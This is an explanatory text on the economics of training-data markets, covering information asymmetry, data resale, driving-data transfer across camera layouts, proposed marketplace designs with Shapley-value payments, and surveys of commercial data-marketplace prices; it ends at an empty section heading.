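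Datasets are easier to inspect than inventions because a seller can show a sample. If a buyer checks 400 boxes chosen at random and finds 20 wrong, the error rate in the whole set is probably between 3% and 7%, provided the boxes come from many different scenes. A sample reveals much less about rare events. If 20 of a set's 10,000 scenes show an animal on the road, a random sample of 100 scenes has only an 18% chance of including any of them. The seller could show the animal scenes instead, but they may be the only ones the buyer wants.

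*Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) tested software agents that inspect information for a buyer and forget whatever they don't buy. Arrow thought that buyers who can't inspect information first might judge it by the average value of similar information in the past.

### Good datasets leave the market

When buyers offer a price based on average quality, owners of good datasets may refuse to sell. Suppose good datasets are worth $100,000 to a buyer and bad ones $10,000, and half of those on offer are good. A buyer who can't tell them apart will pay at most the average, $55,000. Owners who know their dataset is good and want at least $70,000 for it won't sell. Only bad datasets remain, and once buyers realise this, they offer no more than $10,000. The market then loses sales that would have benefited both sides, such as a good dataset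 sold for $85,000.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, described this mechanism using second-hand cars ("lemon" is American slang for a bad one). In the dataset example, good sets would stay on sale if they made up at least two thirds of the total, because the average value would then be at least $70,000.

With many levels of quality, the whole market can disappear. In Akerlof's example, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and every car is worth one and a half times as much to a buyer as to its owner. At any price p up to 2, only owners whose cars have a quality below p will sell, so the average quality on offer is p/2. A car of that quality is worth only 0.75p to a buyer, who would have to pay p, so no car sells at any price.

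The argument depends on owners knowing more than buyers. People learn their car's faults by driving it, but a fleet operator that has never trained a model may not know how useful its footage is. Akerlof shows that trade can continue when both sides are equally uncertain. Suppose owners would accept $70,000 for a good dataset and $5,000 for a bad one, but can't tell which they have. If the two are equally likely, owners should accept $37,500, and buyers would pay up to $55,000. The lemons problem is therefore more likely to affect annotation companies, which check their own labels, than a fleet operator with an unexamined archive. The good datasets kept off the market by this problem are hard to count, because owners who never offer their data leave no record.

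Akerlof lists guarantees and brand names among the usual remedies for buyers' uncertainty about quality. A money-back guarantee is awkward for data, since a buyer who returns a dataset may keep a copy. A brand works better, because customers who find bad labels can take their next order elsewhere. But relying on brands favours established companies over a fleet operator selling its archive once.

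### Why holders keep data to themselves

In the earlier example, drawing the boxes for an hour of one camera's video costs about $7,800, while copying the finished files costs almost nothing. Once the labels exist, giving them to everyone who could benefit would be most efficient. But as Arrow observed of inventions, nobody has a reason to pay for the work if the results will be given away.

Jones and Tonetti (2019), in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*, built a model of this problem, using self-driving cars as an example. Each company's output generates data, as miles driven do for a car company, and that data makes later output better. The data a company can use is:

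data = [αx + (1 − α)x̃N] × Y

Here Y is each company's output, N is the number of companies, x is the share of its own data that a company uses, and x̃ is the share of the other companies' data that it can use. The weight α sets how much a company's own data matters compared with the other companies' data. If 20 companies share all their data and α is one half, each has 21 times as much usable data as it would have alone.

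Companies in the model still withhold data because selling it helps competitors replace them. In the paper's numerical example, a company that sold all its data would face an added 20% yearly risk of being driven out of business. The table shows the results under different rules, with consumption measured against the best possible outcome.

| Rule | Share of data that other companies use | Consumption per person |
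|---|---|---|
| Best possible outcome | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers own the data about them | 49% | 99% |
| Companies own the data | 13% | 90% |
| Nobody may sell data | 0% | 49% |

The best share is below 100% because the model counts lost privacy as a harm. Jones and Tonetti present these figures as illustrations, not estimates for a real economy. The model also assumes that every company's data is equally useful to all the others, which overstates the benefit of sharing if the companies' cars carry different sensors.

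A company may have good reason to keep its dataset, because selling it might bring in little money and would strengthen a competitor. Jones and Tonetti calculate from published image-recognition experiments that doubling the number of training images reduces the error rate by about 6%. A car maker that already has a large archive might pay only a modest price for that improvement.

### Selling the same data again

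Some data is worth less to each buyer as more buyers get it. Liu, Ma and Veldkamp (2025), in *Data Sales and Data Dilution*, argue that this weakens even a seller with no competitors, because the seller can't convincingly promise to stop selling.

Suppose a dataset is worth $100,000 to each buyer, minus $10,000 for every company that has it. The seller earns most by selling five copies at $50,000 each, for a total of $250,000. But once the five have paid, a sixth company will offer $40,000, and the seller gains by accepting. The first five buyers' copies are then worth $10,000 less than they paid. A seventh and an eighth sale lower the value further. Buyers who expect this will refuse to pay $50,000 at the start.

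A contract that limits the number of copies may not help much. Liu and colleagues point out that a seller can rename a dataset, combine its variables or add a little noise, then argue that the result is a different product. Each buyer may also prefer to let the others pay for a lawsuit.

In one model, buyers pay √(1 − β) of what they would pay for the same number of copies if the seller could make a binding promise about future sales. The factor β measures how much buyers care about the future. If they value next year's dollar at 96 cents, β is 0.96 and they pay a fifth as much as they would with the promise. More patient buyers pay a smaller fraction because they give more weight to later years, when competitors will also have the data.

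Subscriptions can solve the problem, but only if old data soon becomes useless. A seller that bills its customers every year loses money if new sales make the data less valuable to them, so it has a reason to limit those sales. Driving data, however, stays useful for years, as the continued use of nuScenes shows, so a customer could cancel and keep working with the old recordings.

Liu and colleagues compared the theory with 3,683 products listed on Datarade, a website that connects data sellers with buyers. About 46% could be bought for a one-off payment, and over 90% were available by subscription or with charges based on use. The theory predicts that sellers short of cash will prefer one-off payments. Consistent with this, sellers with two rounds of venture funding were about 5 percentage points less likely to offer them than sellers with one round. This correlation may have other causes,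 and the most common products were business contact lists, not labelled training data.

It is also uncertain how quickly driving data loses value as others buy it. Unlike a sales lead, which is worth less once ten competitors have called the same person, a labelled example of a pedestrian is just as useful for training a detector however many others have been trained on it. A car maker may still lose a competitive advantage if its rivals buy the same data. An exclusive licence avoids this problem, but then one buyer has to cover the whole cost.

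### Data that fits one car better than another

Castro Fernandez, Subramaniam and Franklin argue in *Data Market Platforms* (2020) that a dataset's value depends far more on the buyer's task than on the dataset's quality. A dataset with fewer missing entries is worth no more than a less complete one if both solve the buyer's problem equally well, and old data is better than fresh data for studying the past. Sellers often base their price on what the data cost them and buyers on the profit they expect, so the two prices may not match.

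For driving data, much depends on the cameras. Kuang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CoIn3D*, explain that a model learns to judge distance partly from the geometry of the cameras that took its training images. Doubling a camera's focal length makes the same car cover four times as many pixels, so a detector used to the old lens may place it much too close. Height matters too. For a level camera, the nearest visible point on the road is at a distance of

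z = H ÷ tan(θ/2)

where H is the camera's height and θ is its vertical field of view. With a 60-degree view, that point is 2.6 metres away for a camera mounted at 1.5 metres, as on a car, and 4.3 metres away for one at 2.5 metres, as on a lorry. Kuang and colleagues write that a vehicle with a new camera layout needs newly recorded and labelled data to train its own model, which is the expense they want to avoid.

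In *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception*, Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) used a simulator to isolate the effect of the cameras, because real datasets also differ in streets and weather. They recorded the movements of all the traffic in 115 scenes and replayed them for 14 camera layouts, on vehicles ranging from a sports car to a fire engine, keeping everything else in the scenes the same. Detectors trained on one layout performed substantially differently on others.

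Bader and colleagues also devised a measure of how far apart two layouts are:

distance = a × (average difference between matched cameras) + (1 − a) × (difference in number of cameras ÷ larger number)

The program pairs each camera with its closest counterpart on the other vehicle and adds up the differences in position, direction and field of view. For a six-camera car and a ten-camera car, the second bracket is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4. The weight a sets the balance between the two parts. Larger distances went with larger changes in performance. A buyer could calculate this figure from the seller's camera specifications without seeing any images, which would avoid a small part of Arrow's paradox. The figure ranks datasets by how well they are likely to transfer, but it can't detect bad labels.

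*Train in Germany, Test in The USA* (2020) reports that lidar-based car detectors can lose accuracy when tested on data from another country. In one comparison on KITTI, a German dataset, a detector trained on KITTI scored 68.9, and one trained on Argoverse, an American dataset, scored 42.8. On Argoverse, however, the detector trained on KITTI scored 37.3, slightly more than the 34.4 of the detector trained on Argoverse itself. A German buyer would therefore have lost a lot of accuracy by training on the American data, though an American buyer might have lost none by training on the German data.

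The type of lidar can widen the gap. A detector trained on Waymo data scored 85.3 on Waymo, 67.0 on KITTI and 16.7 on nuScenes. The nuScenes lidar has 32 laser beams and KITTI's has 64, so nuScenes scans contain fewer points for a car at the same distance. Detectors trained on KITTI and Argoverse also scored badly on nuScenes, which suggests that nuScenes is difficult in itself and the change of sensor explains only part of the drop.

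Software can adapt some recordings to a new vehicle. Kuang and colleagues use laser scans and labels to rebuild each scene in three dimensions, then generate the images other cameras would have taken. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (2025) also generates new views, and reports that they greatly reduce the loss in detection performance between the camera layouts of a small car and an SUV. These methods could widen the market for old datasets, though they can't show what was hidden from every original sensor.

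Even after the images are adapted, the labels keep their original meaning. nuScenes labels both cyclists and parked bicycles as "bicycle", so if a buyer's planning software treats the two differently, someone first has to sort those boxes.

The country where data was recorded matters most for models that learn to drive from recorded human paths. A planner trained in Boston learns to keep right, which is dangerous in Singapore. Flipping the images puts the traffic on the other side but also reverses the writing on every sign. Drivers can turn right at a red light at many American junctions, but German law generally forbids this unless a green arrow sign permits it. A box drawn around a lorry is much more reusable in another country than a recorded turn.

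### Rights in the footage

Buyers also need to know whether the seller has the right to sell the data. A delivery firm may own its vans, but its contract with the dashcam supplier may give the supplier rights over the video. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas call this problem "legal opacity". Buyers can't tell from the data who holds the rights or whether people's consent is valid, and even a proper investigation may leave doubts.

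Street video also shows people who never agreed to appear in it. European data protection law covers information about anyone who can be identified, which can include a face or a number plate. Castro Fernandez and colleagues give the example of a seller who won't share a dataset at any price without a way to protect personal information, because leaking it may be illegal. Blurring reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. If software finds 99.9% of the million faces in an archive, a thousand remain visible. Blurring can also hide which way a pedestrian is looking, which is a clue to whether they are about to cross.

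Mistakes are hard to undo once customers have their own copies. If the seller finds an unblurred face after delivering to ten customers, it has to rely on all ten to delete or replace the file. Models already trained on the file are harder to correct.

*Private Map-Secure Reduce* (Wagh, Stibler and colleagues, 2025) says that negotiating a privacy-protecting agreement often costs more than the parties expect to gain from sharing. The paper gives no measurements, and it proposes a system to replace such negotiations. The claim is still plausible for small sales, because a $20,000 legal review would add 4% to the cost of a $500,000 deal but would cost twice as much as a $10,000 dataset.

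### Would grading make data tradable?

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas argue that uneven quality need not prevent a market in data, since grain and oil also vary in quality and both trade on large exchanges. Grain buyers and sellers quarrelled over quality until they had common grades and standard contracts, a system the paper traces to the Chicago Board of Trade in 1848. Oil went from local trading to worldwide reference prices.

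Grading would probably solve much of the lemons problem, even if the graders made mistakes. In the earlier example, half the datasets are good and their owners want $70,000. Suppose an independent grader judges 90% of good sets and 90% of bad sets correctly. A set graded "good" then has a 90% chance of being good and is worth $91,000 on average, so the owners will sell. The seller would still have to show the grader the data, but would need to trust only one outsider instead of every potential buyer.

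Two datasets with the same grade would still not be interchangeable, whereas a grain warehouse can mix deliveries of one grade and give any of it to a customer. A mill that uses up its grain needs more, but a developer has no use for a second copy of a dataset it already owns. Because mills buy repeatedly, each grain sale also gives the next buyer a recent price for the same product.

Crude oil is a closer comparison. Its value also depends on the buyer, because refineries differ in the types they can process. Traders deal with this by pricing each type above or below a reference crude. Data sellers could try something similar, with a discount for a camera layout that differs greatly from a reference layout. But a useful grade for driving data would have to cover sensor layout, labelling scheme and country as well as label accuracy. Ten layouts, four schemes and twenty countries would produce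 800 categories, and most would have too few sales to establish a price.

Grading also wouldn't settle who owns the footage, although a certificate could record what the seller had checked. It wouldn't address repeated sales either, which aren't a problem with grain because a seller can't sell the same bushel twice. Cheap copying alone doesn't prevent a market, since software, films and maps are also cheap to copy and companies sell them to many customers at a profit. Those products usually work for a new customer with little alteration, and most customers don't compete with the seller. A car maker's recordings, however, suit its own cars best, and the companies most likely to want them are other car makers.

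## Designs for a training data marketplace

A grade can measure how accurate a dataset's labels are, but not how much the data would improve the buyer's own model. Several groups of researchers have designed marketplaces that would measure this improvement by training a model on the data before the buyer pays. In theory, this solves much of the inspection paradox, but someone would have to train many models, and buyers and sellers would have to trust whoever trained them.

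### Selling accuracy instead of data

*A Marketplace for Data* (Agarwal, Dahleh and Sarkar, 2019) proposes a platform that sells better predictions without giving buyers the data. In its example, a logistics company wants to forecast demand for its stock, and shops sell minute-by-minute counts of passers-by. The company can't tell which shops' counts would help, so it can't sensibly bid for any of them. But it knows what forecasting errors cost, so it can offer, say, $1,000 for each percentage point gained in accuracy.

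An ordinary auction would not work well for training data, because the platform can copy the data for every bidder. Castro Fernandez and colleagues point out that buyers who know this will bid low and expect to get the data anyway. In an auction for advertising space, a low bidder risks losing the space because only one advertiser can have it.

The proposed platform works in six steps:

1. It sets a price per point of accuracy before the buyer arrives.
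2. The buyer sends its past demand figures, which the model should learn to predict, and bids an amount per point.
3. If the bid is at least as high as the price, the platform trains a model on all the sellers' data. If the bid is lower, the platform first adds random noise to the data, and adds more of it the lower the bid.
4. It measures how well the model predicts figures kept out of training.
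5. It charges the buyer for the improvement and divides the money among the sellers.
6. It updates the price for the next buyer.

The charge has to discourage buyers from bidding less than the accuracy is worth to them. Agarwal and colleagues use a formula from the auction theorist Roger Myerson:

payment = b × G(b) − ∫₀ᵇ G(z) dz

Here b is the bid and G(z) is the number of points the buyer would gain by bidding z. The first part is the value of the result at the buyer's own bid, and the second is a discount that depends on what lower bids would have achieved.

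Suppose a point is really worth $800 to the buyer and the platform's price is $1,000. The data can add 10 points, and a buyer who bids below the price gets a proportional share of those points.

| Bid per point | Points gained | Payment | Value to the buyer | Buyer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 | 5 | $1,250 | $4,000 | $2,750 |
| $800 | 8 | $3,200 | $6,400 | $3,200 |
| $1,000 | 10 | $5,000 | $8,000 | $3,000 |

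Buyers gain the most by bidding what each point of accuracy is worth to them. If a point is worth $800 to a buyer, bidding $1,000 instead adds two points that are worth $1,600 but cost $1,800. The method works as long as a higher bid never produces a less accurate model. The platform also has to do extra training to find out how accurate the model would have been at lower bids.

The platform picks each price at random from a list of candidates. After each sale, it calculates what every candidate would have earned from that buyer and raises the chance of picking the better ones next time. Over many buyers, its average revenue approaches what the best single price would have earned, though this would take a long time in a market with a dozen buyers a year.

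Even the best single price may not earn the platform the most revenue. If one dataset helps only one type of buyer and a second helps only another type, the platform would earn more by pricing each dataset separately. But finding the best set of prices quickly becomes impractical as the number of sellers grows.

The design suits forecasting better than self-driving cars. Each seller in the paper supplies a series of measurements, and the buyer already has the answers the model should predict. A seller of labelled street scenes supplies the answers too, so the platform would have to pool examples instead of measurements. The buyer also receives only predictions, but a car needs the model on board. A car maker could hardly accept a pedestrian detector that the platform had deliberately made worse because of a low bid.

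Agarwal and colleagues also assume that buyers don't tamper with the task. A buyer who slipped wrong answers into the test data could lower the measured improvement, and so its bill. The design doesn't account for buyers who care about who else uses the data, such as a car maker that might pay for exclusivity.

### Dividing the money

A marketplace could pay each seller according to how much accuracy the model would lose without their data. But if two sellers hold identical data, removing one copy doesn't affect accuracy, so both sellers would earn nothing even if the data is very useful.

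Agarwal and colleagues start instead from the Shapley value, which pays each contributor its average added value over all the orders in which contributors could join. For seller m, the formula is:

value of m = Σ [ |T|! × (M − |T| − 1)! ÷ M! ] × [ G(T with m) − G(T) ]

M is the number of sellers, T is a group of sellers that doesn't include seller m, |T| is the size of that group, and G(T) is the accuracy gained from the group's data. The sum covers every such group, including the empty one. The factorials (3! is 3 × 2 × 1) give the share of orders in which exactly the sellers in T come before m.

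Suppose seller A's data alone adds 10 points of accuracy, seller C's alone adds 6, and both together add 14. A adds 10 points if it joins first and 8 if it joins second (raising the total from 6 to 14), an average of 9. C adds 6 points if it joins first and 4 if it joins second, an average of 5. If each point brings in $1,000, A earns $9,000 and C earns $5,000.

The Shapley value is the only payment rule that pays out all the money, pays equal contributors equally, pays nothing to a seller whose data never helps, and gives a seller the same total whether the platform treats two tasks separately or together.

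The exact calculation is difficult because it needs a trained model for each group of sellers, and twenty sellers form more than a million groups. Agarwal and colleagues reduce the work by sampling random orderings of the sellers. For each ordering, the platform trains one model on the data of the sellers who come before seller m, and another with m's data added.

By their formula, the platform needs about 3,700 orders per seller to be 95% sure that every seller's value is accurate to within 0.1, on a scale where a perfect prediction scores 1. With 20 sellers, that means about 148,000 models. At an hour each, these would take one processor 17 years. The formula is cautious, so fewer orders might be enough, but the platform would have to repeat the work for every new task.

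Zhang and colleagues describe several ways to estimate Shapley values with less computation. One method stops working through an order of examples once more data barely changes the score. Another tracks each example's contribution while the model trains, which avoids training many models. A third replaces the buyer's model with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each new example like the most similar examples in the training data. Exact Shapley values are quick to calculate for this classifier, but they measure the data's value to the classifier rather than to the buyer's model.

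### Copies under another name

A seller can increase its Shapley payment without adding any information. Suppose A lists its data a second time under another name. The model still gains 14 points, but there are now three listings and six possible orders. C comes first in two of them and adds 6 points. In the other four, it comes after at least one listing of A's data and adds only 4. C's average falls from 5 to 4.67, and A's two accounts earn the remaining 9.33. With nine listings, A would earn 9.8 and C would earn 4.2.

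Copying pays better when sellers' data overlaps completely. In the paper's example, two sellers with identical data each earn half the revenue. If the first seller adds one copy, its share rises to two thirds, and if it had nine listings, its share would be nine tenths.

Agarwal and colleagues correct for this by reducing the payment for any listing that resembles others:

corrected payment = Shapley value × e^(−λ × total similarity)

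The total similarity is the sum of the listing's similarity to each of the others, where each similarity ranges from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (an exact copy). λ controls the size of the penalty. The paper's proof sets λ to ln 2, or about 0.69, so that each exact copy halves the payment.

If A's data doesn't resemble C's, A's two accounts now earn 2.33 each. Their total is 4.67, compared with 9 for a single honest listing, so A has no reason to copy. A's copy still slightly reduces C's earnings, from 5 to 4.67. The platform pays out only 9.33 of the 14.

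Agarwal and colleagues prove that if sellers are anonymous, no payment rule can both pay out all the money and protect against copying. With penalties like theirs, one exact copy of a dataset has to cut the payment for each listing by at least half. If the platform keeps the unpaid money, it profits from judging datasets to be similar.

The penalty also hurts honest sellers. Two sellers who independently hold identical data would each earn a quarter of the revenue instead of half. If one of them then lists a copy, that seller's share falls to a sixth, but the other's falls to a twelfth. A seller with enough money could use copies to drive out a competitor.

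The correction has the advantage of rewarding unusual data. A fleet with recordings of snowy mountain roads would keep most of its payment, while ten fleets that had filmed the same motorway would lose much of theirs.

The paper's guarantee covers only exact copies, and a seller might crop or recolour its images to make them look less similar. Castro Fernandez and colleagues consider having the platform refuse duplicates, but object that datasets can resemble each other to any degree, so it is unclear how similar two datasets must be for the platform to refuse one.

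### Testing one dataset at a time

*Try Before You Buy* (Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris, 2020) proposes a design closer to an ordinary marketplace. Sellers post prices for their datasets, and a buyer who pays receives the data. The marketplace also tests each dataset by training the buyer's model on it alone and reporting the accuracy.

The table shows how much training this avoids with 20 datasets.

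| What the platform tests | What the result is for | Models to train |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination of datasets | Finding the best purchase, or exact Shapley payments | 1,048,575 |
| Random orders, as in Agarwal and colleagues | Approximate Shapley payments | About 148,000 |
| Remaining datasets again after each purchase | Choosing what to buy | Up to 210 |
| Each dataset once | Choosing what to buy | 20 |

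In the simplest version, the buyer first buys the dataset with the highest expected profit, which is the value of its accuracy minus its price. The buyer then has to guess what a second dataset would add, because the marketplace hasn't tested the two together. The guess is the second dataset's own score, reduced by an amount that is larger when the last purchase added little compared with its own score and when little room for improvement is left. The buyer stops when the expected gain no longer covers the price. The buyer can also accept a small loss on early purchases, in case later ones make them more useful.

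A more thorough version repeats the tests after every purchase, combining each remaining dataset with the data the buyer already owns.

In simulations, the simple version earned buyers more than 90% of the best possible profit when each extra dataset added no more than the one before. The thorough version matched the best possible profit. Buyers without test results earned less than half of the best possible profit once data became expensive, and some lost money.

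Both versions did worse when datasets were most useful in combination, which could easily happen with driving data. A set of night scenes may train a poor detector on its own but correct the main weakness of one trained on daytime scenes. A car maker could reduce this problem by having the marketplace add each dataset to the car maker's own archive for the test.

Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris also used records of 11.1 million taxi rides in Chicago from the first eight months of 2019. They treated the 15 largest taxi companies as sellers and combined the others into a sixteenth. The buyer wanted to forecast hourly demand in one district, Jefferson Park, for the second half of April, using rides from the previous six weeks. When prices were unrelated to the data's usefulness, both versions again earned more than 90% of the best possible profit.

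This was an easier test than a market in driving data would be. All the taxi records have the same format, so the researchers did not have to deal with different camera layouts or labelling schemes. They also assumed that a buyer's income rises in proportion to accuracy, and they did not study whether sellers would earn enough to take part.

### Agents that read and forget

An AI model can also inspect some kinds of data by reading them. Rahaman and colleagues built a simulated marketplace, the Information Bazaar, where software agents running on language models trade passages from 725 research papers. A buyer's agent posts a question and a budget, and sellers' agents reply with complete passages and prices. The buyer's agent reads the passages and buys the ones it chooses, and the platform then erases the others from its memory. The agent can use the passages it bought to ask follow-up questions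 until the budget runs out.

The researchers generated each question from a particular passage, so they knew which passage answered it. They compared agents that could read the passages with agents that saw only the titles of the papers and sections. The agents that could read the passages bought only the right one more often, by 17 percentage points for GPT-4, 18 for Llama 2 and 5 for GPT-3.5.

Agents that could read passages before buying them also gave better answers for the same spending. When agents couldn't read first, answers stopped improving after an agent had spent about $50 in play money, with passages costing about $10 on average. GPT-4 judged the answers, and in a sample of 50 comparisons, two human judges agreed with it about as often as they agreed with each other.

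The agents made some poor purchases. The order of the passages influenced all three models, and Llama 2 tended to avoid the cheapest passages. GPT-3.5 often bought two passages with the same content unless the researchers first had it simulate a debate about the purchase. These models date from 2023, and current ones would probably choose better.

Training data is harder to judge this way. An agent can read a passage and tell whether it answers a question, but it can't tell from looking at street scenes how much a detector would improve after training on them. It could still do part of the inspection, such as checking every bounding box against its image and reporting how many are wrong. The seller would have to trust the platform to erase the images afterwards.

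### Small trials before a large purchase

*A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators* (Jia, Oala and colleagues, 2026) proposes making test training affordable by doing it on a small scale. "Generators" are the people and organisations that create data. A platform would train small models on samples of each dataset, in a closed environment that the data can't leave, and then estimate how much the full dataset would improve the buyer's full-sized model.

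The estimate relies on models improving regularly as they get more data. Suppose a small detector has an error rate of 20% after training on 1,000 of a seller's scenes, 18.8% after 2,000 and 17.7% after 4,000. Each doubling removes 6% of the remaining errors. If the pattern continues, the error rate will be 13.8% with all 64,000 scenes. If each doubling after the trial removes only 4%, the rate will be 15%, and the buyer will get about 70% of the improvement it expected from the remaining 60,000 scenes.

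The platform would rank datasets by these estimates and recommend combinations of them. Developers could bid for a combination, or pay a price tied to its predicted benefit, perhaps along with a share of later revenue. The sellers would divide the money by a rule like the Shapley value. Small data holders could also form a temporary group for one task and bargain together.

Jia and colleagues have not built or piloted such a platform, and they list many unsolved problems. One is scale, since testing a million datasets for a thousand tasks would take a billion small trials. The estimates also may not hold for all kinds of data and models, because researchers have studied these patterns mainly in certain areas. Sellers might tailor their data to do well in the trial without making it useful in general. If many sellers offer similar data, a better test could help buyers find the cheapest, driving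 prices down.

### Who sees the code and the data

In a design by Castro Fernandez and colleagues, the buyer sends a central platform the code for its task and the price it would pay for each level of success, such as $100 for data that gives 80% accuracy and $150 for more than 90%. The buyer can also send data it already owns and doesn't want to pay for. The platform combines sellers' datasets, runs the code on each combination and calculates what the buyer would pay for it.

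Sellers have to trust the platform not to pass on their data, and buyers have to trust it with code that may be a trade secret. Even without the code, the task can reveal what the buyer is working on, as an order to an annotation company does.

The researchers suggest letting buyers who won't share their code try the data on their own computers, then pay what it turned out to be worth. A buyer could falsely call the data useless and pay nothing, so the rules would have to make honest reporting the buyer's best choice. The researchers were still working on such rules in 2020.

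*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) surveys technologies that could reduce the need for trust. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that keeps its contents hidden even from the computer's owner. It could train a model on a seller's data and release only the score. A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method for proving a statement about data without revealing the data.

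These tools have limits. Users of a trusted execution environment still have to trust its manufacturer, and attackers may find weaknesses in the hardware. Zhang and colleagues warn that this kind of private computing takes substantial extra resources, which matters for a task already as demanding as training a detector. A proof that software ran correctly also doesn't show that the labels are right.

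### Blockchain data markets

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together, so no single company controls it. Its supporters hope to prevent a dominant marketplace from raising fees or setting prices in secret. Allen and colleagues think the timing is good because no marketplace yet dominates the sale of data for AI.

They list 11 blockchain platforms that sell data or access to AI models. Four of them show the range:

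| Platform | What it sells | Who or what sets the price |
|---|---|---|
| Hivemapper | Street-map data from dashcams | The Hivemapper Foundation |
| Ocean Protocol | Access to datasets | The seller, or a formula that follows supply and demand |
| Story Protocol | Licences for creative work and training data | The rights owner |
| Vana | Personal data that users have pooled | Demand from buyers, who pay by destroying digital tokens |

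Hivemapper is the closest of these designs to a marketplace for driving data. Dashcam owners earn tokens for sending in street images, and earn more for images that are recent, unusual or from places in demand. Its customers include companies working on autonomous driving, but they buy access to a map, not scenes with labelled pedestrians.

Ocean Protocol is closer to the research designs. It lets a buyer send an algorithm to run on the seller's servers, so the data never leaves them. However, the buyer still has to reveal the algorithm.

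Allen and colleagues conclude that many of these platforms use blockchains to process payments, but that it is unclear what else decentralisation changes. The operator or the sellers usually set the prices, as on ordinary platforms, and few platforms have tried anything in between.

Central pricing may work better than letting sellers set their own prices. Allen and colleagues cite research on a car-rental platform that took over pricing from the vehicles' owners. Renters paid less and owners earned less per hour rented, but the owners' total revenue rose. This gives some support to the central price in Agarwal and colleagues' design, but a rental car, unlike data, can serve only one customer at a time.

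### Signs of real use

In 2020, Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris knew of no commercial platform that worked like the one Agarwal and colleagues had proposed. But they named four marketplaces, including Otonomo and Caruso, that let buyers test data in a closed environment before buying it. In almost all of the more than 75 marketplaces they surveyed, buyers had to decide whether to buy based on a description, a price and sometimes an outdated sample.

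In 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported two uses of the Shapley value, neither of which involves selling a training dataset. Google's Ads Data Hub uses it to estimate how much each advertising channel contributed to a sale. Bittensor, a blockchain network whose members compete to supply AI services, uses it to reward them, they say. This second example is less certain, because Allen and colleagues describe a simpler rule in which reviewers score the members' work and members are paid according to those scores.

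Existing marketplaces usually divide a payment among sellers by the amount of data or the number of sources, according to Andrés Azcoitia and Laoutaris. These rules don't require training models to test the data, but they can be unfair. In an experiment with Chicago taxi data, a company's size explained only about half of the variation in how much its data contributed to the forecast, partly because the big companies did most of their business in other districts.

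## Data marketplaces in practice

Companies already sell datasets on general-purpose websites, without the test training that researchers have proposed. Most of the trade is in financial figures, marketing contacts and location data. Labelled street scenes are a small part of it, and sellers rarely post a price for them.

### What sellers asked in 2021

Andrés Azcoitia, Iordanou and Laoutaris (2021), in *What Is the Price of Data?*, tried to collect every public price for business data. They found about 180 platforms but could use only nine, mostly because the others let only paying customers browse their catalogues. They wrote programs to copy the product descriptions and prices from those nine and from the websites of 29 individual sellers.

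| Where the products were listed | Products | Paid products | Sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advaneo | 198,743 | 1 | Unknown |
| Carto | 8,182 | 5,283 | 42 |
| AWS | 4,013 | 2,515 | 262 |
| Datarade | 1,592 | 1,592 | 1,262 |
| Five smaller platforms | 663 | 612 | – |
| Sellers' own websites | 771 | 769 | 29 |
| Total | 213,964 | 10,772 | 1,853 |

The total number of products makes the trade look far bigger than it was, because Advaneo had 93% of them and all but one of Advaneo's were free. The researchers suspect that platforms stock free data to attract visitors, in the hope that paying sellers will follow. Almost half of the paid products came from 42 sellers on Carto, a platform for map and location data.

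Only 4,162 of the paid products (39%) had a clear price. Buyers had to ask for the price of the rest. The median price was $1,417 a month for a subscription and $2,176 for a single purchase, but some products cost as much as $150,000 a month or $500,000 outright. Many of those under $100 a month were tidied-up versions of public data, such as company reports that anyone can download from the US financial regulator.

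These are asking prices, and a dataset listed at $2,176 may have sold many times or not at all. Sellers with a standard product can also post a price more easily than those who adapt their data to each customer, so the medians may be a poor guide to what buyers pay in negotiated deals.

A statistical model using only what the listings disclosed could account for more than 84% of the variation in posted prices, and the amount of data was one of the most important factors. One seller of information about podcasts charged roughly 50 cents per podcast. Pricing street video by the hour or image would be less reliable, because the number of objects to label varies so much.

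On AWS, the median price of automotive products was about twice the overall median, and the number of these products more than doubled between late 2020 and August 2021. But AWS sorted products by industry, so "automotive" could include any data about cars. A recent example on AWS Marketplace, *Auto Data*, costs $117,000 for 12 months and covers more than 200 million vehicles and 138 million people. It helps advertisers reach car owners and would be useless for training a pedestrian detector.

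The study can't show how many labelled training sets there were, because it sorted products by industry and had no category for them. There were probably few. The largest categories on both AWS and Datarade were finance and a group covering retail, location and marketing. The second group included 25 of the 33 products that cost more than $30,000 a month.

In the earlier example, drawing boxes for an hour of one camera's video cost about $7,800, so the median price of $2,176 would pay for about 17 minutes. Someone who labelled the full hour would need four buyers at that price to recover the cost of the boxes, not counting the recording or any review.

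### The general platforms since 2021

AWS Data Exchange, Amazon's service for selling datasets, opened in November 2019 with more than 1,000 products from over 80 sellers (Ramel, 2019). During the 2021 study, its catalogue was growing by 3% a month, a rate that would have brought it to about 23,600 products after five more years. AWS now advertises more than 3,500 products, including over 1,000 free or custom ones, from over 300 sellers. AWS may count products differently from the researchers, but the early growth clearly did not last.

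Datarade's catalogue grew from 1,592 products in the 2021 study to 3,683 when Liu and colleagues counted them for their work on repeated data sales. Snowflake, a company that stores and processes business data, runs a marketplace where its customers can buy datasets. *Understanding the Price of Data in Commercial Data Marketplaces*, a later version of the 2021 study, found 889 products from 200 sellers there. It also found that 81% of sellers used only one marketplace besides their own website. A buyer who wants to compare offers therefore has to search several catalogues, each with its own categories.

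AWS's rules come close to what a marketplace needs. According to AWS's instructions, a seller must publish an offer with a price, a duration, a subscription agreement and a refund policy to appear in the public catalogue. A buyer can accept these terms without negotiating. But sellers may also make custom offers, and the rules don't stop them from setting the public price at zero and selling the real product elsewhere.

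### Street images on sale

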